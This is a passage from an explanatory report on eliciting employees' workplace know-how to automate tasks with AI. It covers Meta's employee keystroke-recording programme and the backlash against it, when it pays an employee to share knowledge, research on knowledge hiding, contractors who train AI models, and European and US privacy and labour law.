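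A large company could run the missing test itself. It would randomly assign several similar accounts teams to either visiting engineers or screen recording and an AI interviewer, with the same amount of employees' time for each. The company would then run the resulting workflows on past invoices that neither group had seen. It should record the cost and count how many rare exceptions each workflow handles correctly, because ordinary invoices would probably show little difference.

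The clerk's firm is too small for such a trial. It could start with the invoice log and an AI interviewer, which are cheap, and then pay an engineer for a few days to deal with what is left. The engineer should probably spend most of those days in the warehouse.

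## Employees' consent, privacy and reasons to hold back

A firm can install recording software on the clerk's computer without the clerk's cooperation, but it can't make the clerk explain a four-minute pause or admit to breaking the 2% rule every winter. Much of what a firm can learn therefore depends on whether employees want to help. Events in 2026 at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, showed how employees may react when they have no choice.

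### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

On 21 April 2026, a research scientist at Meta posted a memo about new software that would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on the computers of employees in the United States, and take occasional screenshots (original Reuters report, carried by Khaleej Times as *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data*, 2026). Meta called the programme the Model Capability Initiative (MCI). It ran only on work-related apps and websites, but there were more than 200 of these, according to Ticong (2026) in *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed*.

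Meta said it wanted to train its AI models to use computers. According to the memo, models still struggled with actions such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, and employees could help "simply by doing their daily work". A spokesman said Meta would use the data only to train models, not to assess employees' performance.

Meta's aim differs from documenting how one firm pays its invoices. Almost anyone can show a model how to use a dropdown menu, so Meta could have used volunteers or paid contractors, but the firm has no substitute for the clerk who handles its invoices. Compulsory recording also suits Meta's purpose better than the firm's, because the skill Meta wanted is visible on the screen.

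When Meta employees asked whether they could opt out, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop," according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. The software could also observe Gmail, so he suggested that anyone with concerns avoid checking personal email at work. When someone asked what kind of privacy review the programme had passed, he answered, "the usual kind?" Meta did not run the software in Europe, where, Platformer reports, privacy law and worker protections rule it out.

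The same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. Bosworth had just described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while people direct and review them. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes a later Reuters report that Meta had considered shrinking many teams by 60%, and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called off planning for a second round of cuts hours before the first round began. Nobody has shown that MCI's recordings influenced who lost their job, but employees had reason to suspect a connection.

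On 12 May, flyers appeared in at least five of Meta's US offices, according to *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026). The flyers called the company's mouse-tracking programme an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and asked staff to sign a petition against it, The Next Web reports in *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026). More than 1,800 eventually signed. Their worries included that the programme would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and that the data would be used to build systems that could replace them, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

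Zuckerberg told staff that models improve by "watching really smart people do things", and that Meta was not using the data for surveillance. Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash*, describes a June memo that let everyone pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time. Meta fully exempted only remote workers with limited bandwidth, people who regularly handled sensitive information, and people who could not keep their laptop plugged in. The petitioners replied that they still wanted Meta to scrap the programme.

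On 18 June, Meta discovered that anyone in the company could read data the programme had collected. Ticong reports that the records included private conversations, transcripts and "people & performance data". Meta applied a fix within four hours, but it did not hold. The cause was faulty access permissions, not an outside attack, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that Meta rated the incident 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, where 0 is the most severe. The company said it had no indication that staff had accessed the data improperly, and paused the programme on 22 June. Bosworth admitted that the programme had not met the standards in its privacy review, according to Futurism.

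The programme was still suspended in September. Meta said it had not cancelled the programme permanently and that taking part would be optional if it returned. The company has not said whether it ever trained a model on the recordings. In late October, Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) found no change since September.

The exposure is particularly awkward for any employer that promises not to use recordings in performance reviews. Meta's managers may have intended to keep that promise, but for a time the company's controls did not stop them from looking at the recordings.

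### When sharing doesn't pay

An employee's reluctance can be perfectly rational. Let *b* be what the clerk gains by sharing their know-how, such as a bonus or less tedious work. Let *q* be the amount by which sharing raises the chance of losing the job, and *L* the cost to the clerk of losing it. If money is all that matters, sharing pays only if

*b* > *qL*

Suppose, using invented figures, that *b* is €2,000, *q* is 5% and *L* is €60,000. Then *qL* is €3,000, so the clerk loses €1,000 on average by sharing. Sharing would pay only if *q* were below about 3.3%.

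The firm could raise the bonus, or it could reduce *L* by promising severance pay if the clerk loses the job because of the workflow. These offers aren't equivalent, because the clerk acts on their own estimate of *q*, which may be much higher than the firm's. The table shows what it would take for the clerk to break even if the firm is right that *q* is 5%.

| Clerk's estimate of *q* | Extra bonus needed | Or severance needed | Expected cost of the severance to the firm |
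|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €1,000 | €20,000 | €1,000 |
| 10% | €4,000 | €40,000 | €2,000 |
| 20% | €10,000 | €50,000 | €2,500 |

If the clerk overestimates the risk of losing the job, promising severance is much cheaper for the firm, because it pays only if the job is cut. The promise would be expensive for a firm that secretly plans to cut the job, so the clerk could treat a refusal to put it in writing as some evidence of such a plan.

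The risk also differs between pieces of knowledge. The firm could learn most of the fuel surcharge rule from the invoice log and the buyer, so the clerk protects very little by hiding it. But only the clerk can tell from a phone call whether the warehouse has really counted the parts. The clerk therefore has the strongest reason to withhold what the firm is least likely to find elsewhere.

The calculation leaves out pride in the work, loyalty to colleagues and the wish to get rid of a dull task. It also leaves out the more immediate danger that the clerk could be disciplined for the invoices already paid at up to 6% over.

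### What holding back looks like

*Knowledge hiding in organizations* (Connelly, Zweig and colleagues, 2012) defines knowledge hiding as a deliberate attempt to withhold or conceal something another person has asked for. By this definition, the clerk who does not mention the surcharge because nobody asked about it is not hiding it. The paper distinguishes three forms of hiding and finds that people are more likely to hide knowledge from someone they distrust.

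In **playing dumb**, the employee pretends not to know. The clerk says, "I just follow the 2% rule."

In **evasive hiding**, the employee gives incomplete or misleading information, or promises help but doesn't provide it. For example, the clerk offers to write notes but never does.

In **rationalised hiding**, the employee gives a reason, which may be true, for not answering. For example, a clerk might say that the purchasing department doesn't like people discussing a supplier's terms.

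Playing dumb causes the most trouble for elicitation, because the interviewer hears much the same answer from someone who has forgotten or can't put a skill into words. More questions may help a clerk who has forgotten, but they are likely to make one who is holding back more careful. It is better to check the answers against past decisions. If a clerk says there are no exceptions to a payment limit and the log contains 40 payments over it, the interviewer knows that the account is incomplete, though not why.

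Workers hid what they could do from their employers long before AI. Platformer compares MCI with Taylorism, the century-old practice of timing factory workers and breaking their skills into standard motions. Donald Roy, a sociologist who had worked as a drill operator, recorded how workers responded to such measurement in *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952). Operators on piece rates deliberately produced less than they could because they expected the company to cut the rate if they earned too much. The parallel with automation isn't exact, since a rate cut left them with a job. But Roy's study shows that people will give up money now when they expect their employer to use good performance against them.

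However, employees don't always hold back. At the fashion company Weave, the allocators willingly helped the AI developers, and the company later employed about half as many allocators. Their cooperation is encouraging for firms that want to automate, but employees elsewhere could reasonably conclude that they should hold back.

### Professionals who teach models for pay

Many professionals sell their know-how outside their own workplaces. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. Token Runner cites Mercor listings that offer finance experts $60 to $180 an hour, so the average contractor probably works only an hour or two a day or earns a much lower rate.

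These people write tasks for models and grade the answers. According to *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026), OpenAI was reported in January to be asking contractors, through a training-data firm, to upload real spreadsheets and presentations from previous jobs after removing anything confidential. Even if the contractor is willing, these documents may well belong to a former employer who hasn't agreed to share them.

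An accountant would take this work while the clerk stays silent because *q* differs between them. The clerk is the only source of some of the firm's rules, and sharing them could directly affect one particular job. The accountant is one of 30,000 contractors and hardly changes what a model can do, so refusing would protect nobody's job, including their own. But if every accountant reasons this way, together they may put the whole profession at risk. This may also be why opponents at Meta organised a petition, since an employee who avoided the recording alone would have gained some privacy but no job security.

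Being paid to teach AI models is not secure work either. Token Runner describes a September 2025 email in which Elon Musk's company xAI told its AI tutors that it no longer needed most of the generalists. At least 500 people lost their jobs. The economist Daron Acemoglu points out that few people are employed to teach models compared with the number the models will replace.

Employees may have less choice than contractors. The State of AI reports that Meta moved about 6,500 engineers and product managers into a unit that created coding problems Meta's models could not yet solve. They could join the unit or leave the company, and they called the move "the draft". Six weeks later, Meta told them it would "defer to each individual's choice".

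### The law in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including a log of a clerk's keystrokes and the transcript of an AI interview. Under Article 5, the employer must have a specific purpose for collecting data, collect only what that purpose requires, and keep the data in identifiable form no longer than necessary. Article 13 requires the employer to tell employees what it is collecting and why.

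The employer also needs one of the legal grounds in Article 6. Consent is usually a poor choice because the GDPR requires people to give it freely. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advises in its 2020 guidelines on consent that employees can seldom refuse their employer without fear of the consequences. An opt-in can still be good practice, but it may not make the recording lawful. Many employers would instead rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to show that the recording is necessary and that the employees' interests do not outweigh their own. Employees may object. If the recording is likely to create a high risk for people, Article 35 requires a written impact assessment first.

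People whose messages appear on an employee's screen have rights too. Ticong reports that MCI could capture messages that colleagues outside the United States had sent to American employees, and that privacy advocates thought this could breach the GDPR. At the clerk's firm, a screenshot might include an email from the warehouse about somebody's sick leave, and Article 9 of the GDPR gives health information extra protection.

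German employees often have a collective say as well. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, the employees' elected representatives, before it introduces technical devices "designed to monitor" behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court reads this to include any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Task mining would almost certainly qualify, and so would an AI interviewer that stores answers under employees' names. If the employer and the council can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. A works council can therefore demand limits that an employee would be unlikely to win alone, but employees who have not elected a council lack this protection.

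German law also restricts secret recording. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court ruled that an employer could not covertly log an employee's keystrokes without a concrete suspicion of a crime or other serious misconduct. Section 201 of the Criminal Code makes it an offence to record someone's private speech without authority, so a firm that wanted to record the clerk's calls would need permission from the warehouse staff too.

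Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers employees' emotions from biometric data such as their voice or face, except for medical or safety reasons. An AI interviewer may still ask a follow-up question because a clerk's answer was vague, but using one to detect from the clerk's voice that the clerk is nervous would probably be illegal. This limits how far firms in the EU can train an AI interviewer to pick up a doubtful tone.

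The Act classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk, and Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using it. A tool that only documents a process may not be high-risk, but it could become so if a manager used AI to rank the clerks from the same recordings. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission later proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, so a firm should check which date applies.

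### The law in the United States

American employers have much more freedom. According to AESOP Academy (2026), Ifeoma Ajunwa of Yale told Reuters that federal law places essentially no limit on workplace surveillance. The main federal statute, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, bans intercepting communications without consent, but employers commonly obtain that consent by having employees accept a computer-use policy.

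States add some protection. New York requires private employers that monitor email, internet use or phone calls to give new employees written notice and get their acknowledgement, but the law doesn't give employees a right to refuse the monitoring. California's privacy law gives employees of larger businesses the right to see the personal data their employer holds and, in many cases, to have it deleted. California also generally requires everyone on a confidential call to agree to a recording, which matters for voice interviews.

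The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It doesn't usually protect managers. So an American clerk may have little power to refuse to be recorded when acting alone, but some protection when objecting with colleagues. Stephens (2026) reports in *Meta hits pause on AI-powered employee tracking after internal data leak* that US lawmakers are pushing for new limits on monitoring.

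### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The law sets a minimum, and a firm that wants employees to volunteer their know-how will probably have to offer more.

| Safeguard | What it gives the clerk | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | A chance to refuse | Whether refusing looks disloyal |
| Pause button | Privacy for a known sensitive task | Messages that arrive unexpectedly |
| Review before release | A chance to remove private details and correct mistakes | Whether the clerk also removes the exceptions |
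| Limits on use | Less fear of discipline | Whether the firm can enforce them |
| Bonus | A share of the benefit | The risk to the job |
| Job or severance guarantee | Protection against the largest loss | What happens when the guarantee ends |

How well review and pause controls protect employees depends on how they work. Marble Cognition, which sells recording software, lets its customers, the employers, review data before it reaches a model, but employees need to see the recordings before their managers do. Recording only demonstrations that employees start and stop gives them far more control than background recording with a pause button, though it captures fewer rare cases.

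Having the clerk review a draft is one of the easier safeguards to justify because it also helps the firm. The clerk can correct the conditions on a rule while checking it for private details. A job guarantee costs more, and a firm that is automating to cut jobs can't honestly give one. It could still promise retraining for another post, or no layoffs before a set date.

There is very little evidence that any of these safeguards makes people share more. The students, homeowners and designers in the studies of AI interviewers did not risk their jobs by answering, and the researchers did not test different protections. At Meta, the petition grew from more than 1,500 signatures in early June to more than 1,800 by September, so the pause button didn't satisfy everyone. But the data exposure happened between those dates and may have prompted some of the new signatures, and signing a petition doesn't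 show how much someone would tell an interviewer.

Since 1976, NASA has run a system through which American pilots and other aviation staff report safety problems in confidence. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. The system has received more than a million reports, many from people describing their own mistakes. This suggests that confidentiality and limits on punishment can together encourage people to report their mistakes. However, pilots who do so aren't helping to automate their own jobs, so the same protections may do less for a clerk who is mainly afraid of losing their job.

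The easiest first step for the clerk's firm is to promise in writing, before the first interview, that it won't discipline anyone for past payments above the limit, except in cases of fraud. The firm gives up very little if it was happy with those payments, and employees have one less reason to hide the surcharge.

A larger company could test whether the more expensive safeguards are worth the money. It could randomly offer some accounts teams a severance guarantee before their interviews and others only the standard terms, then compare how many of the over-limit payments in each team's log the employees explain without prompting. The interviewer should not see the log until after the interviews.
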